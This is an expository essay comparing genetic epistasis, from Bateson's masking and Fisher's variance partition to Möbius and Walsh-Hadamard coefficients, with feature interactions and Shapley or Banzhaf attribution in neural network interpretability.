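# Epistasis and the genotype-phenotype map as a precedent for feature interactions in neural networks

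## Genotype, phenotype and the two meanings of epistasis

Epistasis is the dependence of a gene variant's effect on which variants an organism carries elsewhere in its genome. Geneticists have argued about its importance for more than a century. If it is rare or weak, a biologist can predict a trait such as height by measuring each variant's effect and adding the effects together, but if it is common and strong, the prediction will be inaccurate and no list of single-variant effects will explain the trait. Researchers who try to explain artificial neural networks face the same kind of question when they break a network into parts and score each part's contribution to some behaviour. The scores explain the behaviour well only to the extent that the parts act separately.

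A locus is a position in the genome, and a variant (or allele) is one of the forms found there. An organism's genotype is the combination of variants it carries. A phenotype is a measured trait of an organism or a molecule, such as coat colour, growth rate, or how tightly a protein binds its target. The genotype-phenotype map is the function that assigns a phenotype to each genotype.

An organism with one copy of each gene and forty loci that each come in two variants has $2^{40}$ possible genotypes, more than a trillion, and nobody can measure them all. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on genotype-phenotype maps, calls the size of the genotype space an apparently insurmountable problem. But if the effects of the forty loci add, 41 numbers describe the whole map, one for a starting genotype and one for the change at each locus. Much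 of the appeal of additive models comes from needing so few numbers.

### Bateson: one gene masks another

The British biologist William Bateson introduced the adjective "epistatic" in a lecture to zoologists in August 1907, published as Bateson (1907), *Facts limiting the Theory of Heredity*. (Later authors often date the term to 1909, including Zhang (2017) in *Epistasis Analysis Goes Genome-Wide*.) Gregor Mendel's words "dominant" and "recessive" describe two variants at the same locus. In 1903 Bateson had still called grey coats in mice dominant to black ones. By 1907 he had come to think that grey and black depend on separate factors, each of which an animal either has or lacks, so "dominant" was the wrong word. He proposed to call a character epistatic if it has to be "lifted off" before a lower, "hypostatic" character can show. Grey is epistatic to black because a grey mouse would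 be black without the grey factor.

In Bateson's scheme the grey and black factors act on a further factor, the colour factor, without which a mouse is albino. Suppose a breeder mates a pure-breeding grey mouse with an albino that also lacks the grey factor. Both animals have the black factor, so it plays no part in the differences among their descendants. All the offspring are grey, and each has one working copy of the grey factor and one of the colour factor. If these offspring mate with each other, Mendel's rules predict that 9 in 16 of the next generation inherit both factors, 3 in 16 only the colour factor, 3 in 16 only the grey factor, and 1 in 16 neither. If each locus governed its own visible trait, as the loci for seed shape and seed colour do in Mendel's peas, there would be four kinds of mouse in the ratio 9:3:3:1. But mice without the colour factor are albino whether or not they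 have the grey factor, so the last two classes look the same and the ratio is 9 grey to 3 black to 4 albino.

The grey factor turns a black mouse grey but does nothing to an albino, so its effect depends on another locus. Geneticists would now say that the colour locus masks the grey locus and is epistatic to it.

Other mechanisms merge other classes of offspring. *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* recounts an experiment in which Bateson and Reginald Punnett crossed white-flowered peas and got purple offspring, which in turn produced 9 purple plants for every 7 white. The purple pigment needs two enzymes that work in sequence, and a plant that lacks either one is white. In shepherd's purse, a weed, the botanist George Shull found 15 plants with triangular seed capsules for every one with oval capsules. *Unveiling the Mysteries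 of Non-Mendelian Heredity in Plant Breeding* treats this as a classic case of gene interaction. The ratio is expected if either of two genes is enough to produce a triangular capsule. A breeder can therefore use the ratio to tell whether a trait needs both genes or at least one of them, without any chemistry.

### Fisher: what an additive fit leaves over

The statistician Ronald Fisher used a similar word for something else. In 1918 he showed that a trait that varies smoothly, such as human height, can come from many Mendelian loci of small effect. He analyzed the trait's variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. His method finds the effects for each locus that, when summed, best fit the trait across the population. Part of the genetic variance this sum leaves unexplained comes from dominance, where the effects of the two copies at a single locus do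 not add. The rest arises because effects also fail to add across loci, which Fisher called "epistacy".

*Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models*, a paper on the statistics of disease genetics, describes the two meanings of epistasis as analogous but stresses that they are not the same, and says that the blurred language has not helped. One difference is symmetry. Bateson's masking gives the two genes unequal roles, as *eQTL Epistasis* points out, because one acts and the other modifies, whereas Fisher's remainder belongs to the pair and has no direction.

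A larger difference is that **Bateson's usage concerns mechanism and Fisher's concerns variance in a population.** If every mouse in a colony has two copies of the colour factor, all the differences in coat colour come from the grey locus. A one-locus fit (with its dominance term) then accounts for them completely, and Fisher's epistatic variance is exactly zero. If a few albinos are brought in and allowed to breed, that variance can rise above zero, even though the chemistry of pigment has not changed in any mouse. *A Developmental Systems Perspective on Epistasis* states the general rule that statistical epistasis depends on both the biological interaction and the frequencies of the variants. A geneticist who finds little statistical epistasis in a population has therefore learned much more about that population than about whether the genes interact.

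The two meanings are now called functional and statistical epistasis. Functional epistasis means that a variant's effect depends on the variants at other loci. Statistical epistasis is the part of a population's genetic variance, apart from dominance, left over after the best additive fit. Some authors divide functional epistasis further, but *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* treats any dependence of a mutation's effect on its context as epistasis and regards Bateson's masking as a special case. The word "interaction" is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics*, biologists use it for a mechanism and statisticians use it for a departure from a mathematical model. The article adds that most such models are convenient fictions, and a departure from one bears on mechanism only if the model itself does.

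In the simplest case of Fisher's partition of variance, the phenotypic variance $V_P$ is the sum of additive, dominance, epistatic and environmental components, $V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E$.

Broad-sense heritability, $H^2 = (V_A + V_D + V_I)/V_P$, is the fraction of phenotypic variance due to genetic effects of every kind. If $H^2$ for height is 0.8 in a population, genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variance in height in that population under its living conditions. $H^2$ does not show how the genes combine.

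Narrow-sense heritability, $h^2 = V_A/V_P$, counts the additive part alone. It cannot exceed $H^2$, and the difference between them is the share due to dominance and epistasis together. Breeders rely on $h^2$ because parents pass on single variants more dependably than they pass on whole combinations. (The "missing heritability" of human genetics is a different gap, between estimates from relatives and estimates from measured DNA.)

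*Plant biochemical genetics in the multiomics era* reports that most of the genetic variance researchers observe in quantitative traits is additive, but also warns against neglecting epistasis at many of the loci involved. These statements are compatible once we distinguish the two meanings of epistasis.

### Features, components and attributions

A neural network is a function with a very large number of weights, which are values that are adjusted during training. An input passes through a series of layers, and the intermediate results are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block of neurons, which processes each position separately. Heads, neurons and whole layers are components, meaning parts that a researcher can point to in the code.

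Features are harder to identify than genetic loci, which have specific positions in the genome. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, defines features as the basic units of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors. A feature might represent a language, a city or a grammatical number, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. The review also describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

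Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures the change in the output. Patching replaces the activation with the one that the same component produced on another input. In the review's illustration, a researcher runs a model on a text about the Colosseum in Rome and stores the activations, then runs it on a text about the Eiffel Tower in Paris and inserts one stored activation from a feed-forward layer. If the prediction switches from "Paris" to "Rome", that layer helps supply the city. Measuring the effect always requires a number, called the output metric, such as the model's prediction error or the gap between its scores for two answers.

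Neural networks also have too many combinations of parts to test them all. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. A researcher could choose which heads to ablate in $2^{144}$ ways, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. This is why researchers want explanations that assign one number to each part.

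An additive attribution is such an explanation. It gives each part one score, and the scores sum to the output's change from a baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution (2025)* calls this summing requirement completeness and notes that linear models have one canonical attribution, while other functions need a new definition. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions (2026)*, for example, describes masking some parts of an input by replacing them with baseline values. One popular definition of attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

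Attribution scores can hide an interaction. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* gives $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1x_2$ as the standard example of one. Moving both inputs from a baseline of 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3, although changing either input alone does nothing. The Shapley value gives each input 1.5, so the scores add up to the full change of 3 even though the function has no additive part. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (Forré and Jansma, 2025) describes Shapley values as a way of projecting interactions back onto the single parts. A complete attribution leaves no remainder, unlike Fisher's additive fit, whose remainder a geneticist can measure. Scores that sum correctly are therefore no evidence that the parts act separately.

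### Who has made the comparison

Research on epistasis and research on feature interactions share a source in Fisher's work on variance. *Finding Structure in Language Models (2024)* traces research on feature interactions to the analysis of variance that Fisher published in 1925, which splits an outcome into main effects of single factors and interaction effects of groups of factors. Fisher had developed the idea of variance for his 1918 paper on heredity.

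Explicit comparisons are recent, and they do not all compare the same things. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) applied the idea of synthetic lethality, where deleting either of two genes alone is harmless but deleting both kills the organism, to the neurons of a worm. They looked for neurons that matter only when removed together, and their model of the worm's nervous system predicted 58 pairs and 46 triplets whose loss would reduce control of the muscles.

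In the outlook of their 2020 review, Manrubia and colleagues compared organisms to deep networks, which also produce complex behaviour from thousands or millions of simple parts. They observed that engineers and theorists concentrated on the training process rather than on the values of individual weights. They suggested that biologists might likewise understand how whole organisms vary by studying the evolutionary processes that shaped them, without first learning what every component does. The comparison gives little support to attempts to explain either organisms or networks by their parts.

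The word "epistasis" has since spread beyond genetics. Forré and Jansma list it, alongside "synergy", among the names that different sciences give to higher-order interactions. *Statistics of a multi-factor function from its Fourier transform (2026)* treats gene effects and epistasis as instances of one mathematical scheme for functions of many inputs, and is written with AI systems in mind as another instance. *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models (2025)* compares the attention mechanism to epistasis because attention weighs loci in relation to one another, though it uses the network as a tool for studying genes.

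The most literal borrowing of epistasis is in ablation experiments. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) removed rows of weights from DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. Removing one row raised the model's prediction error by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about seventy times the sum. They call the excess over the sum "pairwise epistasis". Vaidyanathan and colleagues also study departures from additivity, using patching experiments, but call them interaction effects, a term from causal statistics.

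Put side by side, the terms pair off as follows.

| Genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Variant at a locus | Component, or feature |
| Gene knockout | Ablation |
| Phenotype | Output metric |
| Wild type (the standard, unmutated form) | Baseline |
| Variant frequencies in a population | Feature frequencies in a set of inputs |

Measuring functional epistasis requires only knockouts, a phenotype and a wild type for comparison. The equivalents in a neural network are ablations, an output metric and a baseline. Statistical epistasis also depends on genotype frequencies in a population, so its network counterpart would change with the choice of test inputs, even if the weights stayed fixed.

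These parallels between genetics and neural networks are hypotheses. Gene knockout and network ablation are clearly similar procedures, but their results may not be similar. Interactions in networks may not be as large as those in cells, involve as many parts at a time, or be absorbed as easily by an additive fit. The parallel between allele frequencies and input frequencies seems the weakest, because populations inherit their allele frequencies while experimenters choose their inputs.

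## How interactions are written down in genetics and in network attribution

Knockout experiments in genetics and ablation experiments in neural networks produce the same kind of table. Each row lists the parts left in place and the resulting phenotype or output metric, so $n$ parts give $2^n$ rows. Geneticists and neural network researchers both break this table down into effects of single parts, pairs and larger groups. They use the same formulas under different names, but the numbers depend on choices that readers can easily overlook.

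Three systems with two parts each illustrate most of the important points. An AND system outputs 1 if both parts are present and 0 otherwise, as with the purple pigment in Bateson and Punnett's peas, which needs two enzymes. An OR system outputs 1 if at least one part is present and 0 otherwise, as with the triangular capsule of shepherd's purse. In an averaging system, each part present adds 1/2 to the output, whether or not the other is present.

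### Interaction terms measured from a baseline

Let $y_{10}$ be the output when only part 1 is present, $y_{01}$ the output when only part 2 is, and $y_{00}$ and $y_{11}$ the outputs with neither and with both. Adding part 1 to the empty system changes the output by $y_{10} - y_{00}$. Adding it when part 2 is already there changes the output by $y_{11} - y_{01}$. The pairwise interaction term is the difference between these effects:

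$$(y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}) = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average.

Biochemists call this comparison a mutant cycle. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, the four measurements come from a wild-type protein, two single mutants and the double mutant. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* uses the same expression for two parts of a network's input. The excess of about 2.01 that Tzanakakis and colleagues found for two rows of weights in DNABERT-2 is also an interaction term of this kind.

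With three parts, the third-order term is the amount by which the third part changes the interaction between the other two. Written out, it is $y_{111} - y_{110} - y_{101} - y_{011} + y_{100} + y_{010} + y_{001} - y_{000}$. The general rule is easier to state with sets. If $v(S)$ is the output when exactly the parts in $S$ are present, the interaction term for $S$ is

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

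where $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The sum runs over every subset of $S$, including the empty one, and the sign flips with each part left out. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. Forré and Jansma trace it to August Möbius's work on number theory in 1832, which Gian-Carlo Rota later extended to a much wider class of ordered structures.

Game theorists arrived at the same quantity in a different way. They define $v(S)$ as the payoff that a coalition $S$ of players can secure together. The Harsanyi dividend is the part of that payoff that no smaller coalition accounts for. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) points out that the dividend equals the Möbius term when the players are a model's input features.

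The transform turns $2^n$ outputs into $2^n$ terms without losing information, because each output can be recovered as $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T)$. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, computed the terms for a version of the language model BERT that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, and the pair has a strongly positive one. All the terms together give a score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that includes it, and the score falls to −0.96.

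Larger interactions can exist even when there are no pairwise ones. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives the example of three-part parity, a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If random values replace any missing inputs, the average output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are known. Every single and pairwise term is therefore zero, and the third-order term is +1/2 or −1/2.

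### Starting from the empty or the intact system

Geneticists usually start from an intact organism and remove genes, while many attribution methods start from a fully masked input and unmask features. The choice of starting point changes the terms, even though the table of outputs stays the same.

To describe the example systems from the intact state, let $r_i = 1$ if the researcher has removed part $i$ and 0 otherwise. AND becomes $1 - r_1 - r_2 + r_1 r_2$. Removing either part eliminates the output, and the pairwise term corrects for subtracting the same loss twice when both are removed. OR becomes $1 - r_1 r_2$. Removing one part alone has no effect, so the entire loss is in the pairwise term. Geneticists would recognise OR as redundancy, the pattern behind synthetic lethality, and the DNABERT-2 rows come close to this pattern. When the systems are described from the empty state, AND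 has only a pairwise term and OR has large single-part terms.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld match the two kinds of measurement with quantities from causal statistics. The pure indirect effect of a part is the change from adding it to the empty state, which is its single-part term $a(\{i\})$. The total indirect effect is the change from removing it from the intact state, which equals the sum of all the terms that include the part, at every order. For AND, the pure effect is 0 and the total effect is 1; for OR, they are 1 and 0; for the average, both are 1/2. The effect measured by ablating one attention head in an otherwise intact network therefore includes that head's interactions with all the others.

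### Coefficients averaged over backgrounds

A researcher can avoid favouring one starting point by averaging over all settings of the other parts, which geneticists call the background. The usual way is to code each part as $x_i = +1$ if it is present and $x_i = -1$ if it is absent, and write

$$y = f_0 + \sum_i f_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij} x_i x_j + \dots$$

Each coefficient is an average of outputs with alternating signs:

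$$f_S = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x y(x) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

This is the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a version of the Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) explain what the coefficients mean in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. $f_0$ is the mean output over all states, and $f_i$ is half the average effect of adding part $i$. The pairwise coefficient $f_{ij}$ is a quarter of the pairwise interaction term, averaged over backgrounds.

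Dupic and colleagues use AND to show how far the two descriptions can differ. Measured from the empty state, AND is pure interaction, with a single pairwise term of 1. In the averaged description, it has a mean, two additive effects and a pairwise interaction, all equal to 1/4.

If all states are equally common, the products of the $x_i$ are uncorrelated with one another. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out $f_0$. For AND this is $3 \times 1/16 = 3/16$, of which the two single-part coefficients supply $2/16$. **Two thirds of the variance of AND is additive**, although neither part does anything alone. The best additive fit has values of 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4 where the true outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it is wrong by 1/4 in every state. (The additive share also depends on how common each state is.)

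To convert between the descriptions, let $z_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, so that $z_i = (1 + x_i)/2$. AND is the product $z_1 z_2$, which multiplies out to $\tfrac14(1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2)$. In general,

$$f_S = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|}}, \qquad a(S) = 2^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} f_T$$

where $T$ runs over all sets that contain $S$. Both conversions are linear and exact. The first one shows where the additive part of AND comes from: every averaged coefficient includes a fraction of each higher-order term above it. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* compares the baseline description to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near one point, and the averaged description to a Fourier expansion, which describes it as a whole.

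Researchers often drop the higher-order terms and fit the rest by least squares. Dupic and colleagues show that both codings still give identical predictions if the fits stop at the same order. However, dropping terms affects the coefficients differently in the two codings. Dropping the pairwise term from AND leaves $f_1$ and $f_2$ at 1/4, but in the coding with 0 and 1, the single-part coefficients rise from 0 to 1/2 because they now account for some of the missing interaction.

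Papers also scale the averaged coefficients differently. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* multiplies each coefficient by 2 for every part involved, which changes the four coefficients of AND from 1/4 each to 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. A reader who compares interaction sizes between papers has to check the scaling first.

In network experiments, the averaging can come from how the researcher defines absence. Suppose a researcher "removes" a part of the AND system by replacing it with a random draw that is present half the time. The average output is then 1/4 with both parts replaced, 1/2 with one replaced and 1 with neither replaced. The Möbius formula then gives 1/4 for the baseline, 1/4 for each part and 1/4 for the pair, the same as the averaged coefficients. A researcher who instead sets removed parts to zero gets a pairwise term of 1, four times as large, for the same system. Sarpong and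 Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the definition of $v$ is often the most consequential modelling choice in attributions based on Shapley values.

On/off coding is a simplification. A site in a protein can hold any of twenty amino acids, and *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* (Faure, Lehner and colleagues, 2024) generalises the averaged coefficients to any number of states per site. Activations in a network vary continuously, but an ablation compares only two values of each. If an output depends on both $x_1$ and $x_1^2$, as in an example from Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, the Möbius transform puts both effects into the single-part term, because only effects that need several parts count as interactions.

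### How much the choice matters in real measurements

*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* applies both descriptions to a PDZ domain, a small protein module that binds the end of a partner molecule. Two of the three mutations are in the domain, and the third, T-2F, is in the partner. The phenotype is the free energy of binding, and higher values mean weaker binding. Against the wild-type domain, T-2F raises the energy by 2.22 kcal/mol, a large loss of binding. In the other three backgrounds it lowers the energy, by about 0.1, 1.5 and 2.2. The average effect across all four is −0.41, so T-2F looks harmful in the wild type but nearly neutral and slightly helpful on average.

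The interaction between T-2F and one of the domain mutations, H372A, is −3.76 when measured from the wild type and −2.92 when averaged over genetic backgrounds. The third-order term is 1.67 in both descriptions because it involves all three mutations, so there is no background left to average over.

The same paper analyses four mutations in the Shaker potassium channel. The mean size of the terms measured from the wild type rises with interaction order, from 6.94 for single mutations to 7.91 for pairs, 11.08 for triples and 19.07 for all four. After averaging, the terms below fourth order shrink to between 1.6 and 2.0, while the fourth-order term remains 19.07. The paper concludes that the four positions work as one cooperative unit.

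That conclusion depends partly on the scaling. With parts coded as +1 and −1, the fourth-order coefficient is 19.07/16, or about 1.2. Squaring the coefficients from the paper's data shows that single mutations account for about 52 per cent of the variance across the sixteen versions of the channel, and the fourth-order term for about 19 per cent. That is still a lot for one interaction, but calling it "the largest term by far" would give readers a quite different picture of the channel.

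Averaged coefficients also depend on the experimenter's choices. Dupic and colleagues object to calling them "reference-free" because the coefficients change if a researcher adds a locus to the study or holds one fixed. For example, if part 2 of the AND system is always present, the output is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1$, so the coefficient of part 1 doubles and the interaction term disappears.

Whether two mutations interact also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose each of two mutations halves the size of a yeast colony, and the double mutant grows to a quarter of the normal size. On the original scale the interaction is 1/4 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 1/4. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, since each mutation halves the colony whether or not the other is present. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*,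 examined a common formula that mixes the scales by subtracting the product of the single-mutant values from the double-mutant value. Its result always has the same sign as that of the consistent multiplicative formula for pairs of mutations, but may not for triples. When they recalculated 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast with the multiplicative formula, 12 per cent changed sign.

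### Shapley and Banzhaf values

An additive attribution has to put the interaction terms somewhere. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the parts it involves:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}$$

For AND, each part gets half of the pairwise term of 1, which is 1/2. For OR, each part gets its own term of 1 plus half of the pairwise term of −1, for a total of 1/2. For the average, the pairwise term is zero, so each part keeps its own term of 1/2. Averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts can be added gives the same values. The output rises from 0 to 1 when the second part is added in an AND system, and when the first part is added in an OR system. Each part is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its average contribution is 1/2 in both systems.

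The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a part's effect over all backgrounds. In terms of the interactions it is

$$\beta_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}$$

Comparing this with the conversion formula shows that $\beta_i = 2 f_i$. The Banzhaf value in game theory equals the background-averaged effect of a single mutation in genetics. With two parts, both also equal the Shapley value, so all three systems have the same scores.

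| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither, one or both parts | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| Gain from adding one part to the empty state | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Loss from removing one part from the intact pair | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pairwise term from the empty state | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Averaged coefficients $f_0, f_1, f_2, f_{12}$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
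| Additive share of variance, all states equally common | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With more than two parts, Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ. If three parts must all be present for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Shapley values sum to the full output, while the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4. If any two of the three parts are enough, the Shapley values are still 1/3, but the Banzhaf values are 1/2 and sum to 3/2. Banzhaf values therefore lack completeness, meaning they don't always sum to the full output, but each one is a simple average effect.

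The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ because they weight the backgrounds differently. The Banzhaf value weights every background equally, and in a large system nearly all backgrounds have about half the parts missing. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, about 95 per cent of the possible backgrounds contain between 60 and 83 of the other 143 heads. The Shapley value gives each background size the same total weight, so the single background with every other head intact gets 1/144 of the total. Both values therefore mostly describe what a head does when many other heads are missing.

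Each value also comes from fitting an additive model to the full table of outputs. Kang and colleagues explain that an ordinary least-squares fit with all states counted equally gives the Banzhaf values. The Shapley values come from a weighted fit that must match the empty and intact states exactly. Fisher's method is also a least-squares fit. Faure and colleagues explain that Fisher weighted genotypes by how common they are in a population, while background averaging counts all possible genotypes equally. For organisms with one copy of each gene, Banzhaf values are therefore the additive effects that Fisher's method would find if every genotype were equally common.

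### Indices that keep some of the interactions

Some methods compromise between $n$ scores and $2^n$ terms by reporting interactions only up to a chosen order. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that these methods start from the same full set of interactions and differ in how they distribute them.

The Shapley interaction index, the oldest extension of the Shapley value to pairs and larger groups, does not satisfy completeness. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the index gives single parts their ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the whole change. For AND, it gives each input 1/2 and the pair 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. The index also spreads interactions among larger groups down to the smaller groups within them. In the three-part parity example, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* finds that it gives every pair a score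 of +1/4 or −1/4, although no pair interacts on its own.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) adds a rule meant to stop such leakage. Each score below the chosen order is the Möbius term, and each score at that order also includes an equal share of every larger interaction that contains the group. *Faith-Shap* instead chooses the scores that best reproduce the whole table of outputs under the Shapley weighting. *TT-FSI* (2026) writes each Faith-Shap score as the Möbius term plus a correction for the interactions left out. If no interaction exceeds the chosen order, the corrections are zero and the scores reproduce the function exactly. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley-Taylor scores are also exact in that case. At second order, both indices give AND a pairwise score of 1 and OR a pairwise score of −1, so both distinguish the example systems.

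The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap disagree when a system has interactions larger than the ones being scored. In the earlier example, the system needs all three parts. If only single parts and pairs are scored, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each part and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/6 and 1/2. Both sets of scores sum to 1. The negative scores in Faith-Shap improve the fit, but a reader could take them to mean that adding a part sometimes lowers the output, which it never does.

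### What a list of single-part scores loses and keeps

The Shapley values of all the parts sum to the total change in output, and each part's Banzhaf value is its average effect. Both values are 0 for a part that never affects the output, but they can also be 0 for a part that does. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two parts is present and 0 otherwise. Adding either part raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so both parts have Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0.

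The list of scores doesn't show how the components combine, so a researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour can't use it to predict what a particular intervention will do. If two components each score 1/2, removing one will end the behaviour in an AND system, leave it unchanged in an OR system, and halve it in an averaging system.

Measuring each part's effect twice, once by removing it from the intact system and once by adding it to the empty one, recovers some of this information. The loss from removal minus the gain from addition equals the sum of all the interaction terms that include the part. For $n$ parts this takes $2n + 2$ measurements instead of $2^n$, or 290 for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. With two parts, the difference is the pairwise interaction term. With more parts, positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a difference of zero does not prove that a part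 has no interactions.

How much accuracy a list of scores loses by leaving out interactions depends on the task. Kang and colleagues compared explanations with the same number of terms, measuring how well each reproduced a model's outputs when different words, sentences or other inputs were removed. For film reviews, and for a decision-tree model that diagnoses breast cancer, explanations with interaction terms did much better than Shapley or Banzhaf values, by up to a factor of two. For a reading-comprehension model that answers multiple-choice questions, interactions added little to the best additive explanation. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because a single sentence of the passage usually contains the whole answer.

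## Why additive models can fit well when the parts interact

An additive model can capture two thirds of the variance of an AND system. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in living populations, where additive models fit traits well even though genes interact inside cells. Geneticists mostly agree on the mathematics behind this but disagree about what a good additive fit is evidence for.

### The average effect is a slope

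The additive fit that Fisher introduced in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918) is a linear regression. Humans and most other animals carry two copies of each gene, so at a locus with variants $A_1$ and $A_2$ an individual has zero, one or two copies of $A_2$. If we plot everyone's phenotype against that count and fit a least-squares line, the slope is what Fisher called the average effect of substituting $A_2$ for $A_1$. With many loci, one regression includes all the counts, and each locus gets its own slope.

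*The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (Lee and Chow, 2013) gives a small example. In a population of 100, 40 individuals have no copy of $A_2$, 40 have one and 20 have two. The first copy raises the phenotype by 3 units and the second lowers it by 2, so the three phenotypes can be written as 0, 3 and 1. No straight line passes through all three points. The best-fitting line has a slope of 6/7 and accounts for only 22 per cent of the variance.

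The slope and the fit change with the frequencies, even though the gene works in the same way in all three populations. Suppose individuals mate at random and $A_2$ has a frequency of 0.1. Then 81 per cent have no copy, 18 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. The slope is 2.5, and the line accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. If $A_2$ has a frequency of 0.9 instead, the slope is −1.5 and the line accounts for 67 per cent.

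Least squares minimizes the squared errors around the fitted line. Since the variance along the line and the variance of the errors add up to the total, it also maximizes the variance along the line, which is the additive variance $V_A$. Dominance and epistatic variance are whatever remains. Additive gene action therefore contributes only to $V_A$, while dominance and epistasis contribute to both $V_A$ and their own variance components.

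In a 1930 review of Fisher's book on natural selection, the American geneticist Sewall Wright observed that constant values for each gene could match the phenotypes exactly only if there were no dominance or epistasis, and he thought both were important. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that remarks like this gave later readers the false impression that Fisher had ignored interactions. The average effect includes interactions because it averages over the gene combinations that exist in the population. Frank calls this a statistical form of additivity, which can hold whether or not the genes interact physiologically.

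Fisher also described the average effect as the change measured in an experiment that swaps copies of one variant for another. The two definitions can differ. If an experimenter replaces randomly chosen copies of $A_1$ in Lee and Chow's example, the phenotype rises by 4/3 on average, not 6/7. Lee and Chow recover 6/7 by making four substitutions of the first kind for every three of the second, which preserves how copies combine into genotypes in that population. Similarly, the mean effect of ablating a component need not equal its coefficient in a regression on natural inputs.

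### Rare variants and the U-shaped distribution

In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) found that additive variance typically made up over half of the genetic variance in the populations they surveyed, and often nearly all of it, even though research on biological pathways suggests that gene interactions are important. They attribute the large additive share to most variants being either rare or nearly universal.

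A clear example is a model with two loci, B and C, where neither variant has a fixed effect. Individuals with genotype BBCC or bbcc have a phenotype of $2a$, those with BBcc or bbCC have 0, and everyone else has $a$. An extra copy of B raises the phenotype by $a$ in CC individuals, lowers it by $a$ in cc individuals and does nothing in Cc individuals.

If C has frequency $q$, the average effect of B is $a(2q-1)$. At $q = 0.5$ the two kinds of background cancel and the average effect is zero. At $q = 0.1$ most individuals are cc, and the average effect is $-0.8a$, close to the $-a$ that B would have if everyone were cc. The variance components are

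$$V_A = a^2(H_B + H_C - 4H_BH_C), \qquad V_{AA} = a^2H_BH_C$$

where $V_{AA}$ is the epistatic variance and $H$ is the proportion of individuals that carry one copy of each variant at a locus, $2p(1-p)$ for a variant with frequency $p$. When variants are rare, both values of $H$ are small and their product is much smaller.

If B and C both have a frequency of 0.1, the additive share of the genetic variance is 0.88. It falls to 0.69 at a frequency of 0.2, 0.43 at 0.3, 0.14 at 0.4 and zero at 0.5. A geneticist who studied only a population with frequencies of 0.1 would probably think that the loci hardly interact, although at 0.5 all the genetic variance comes from their interaction.

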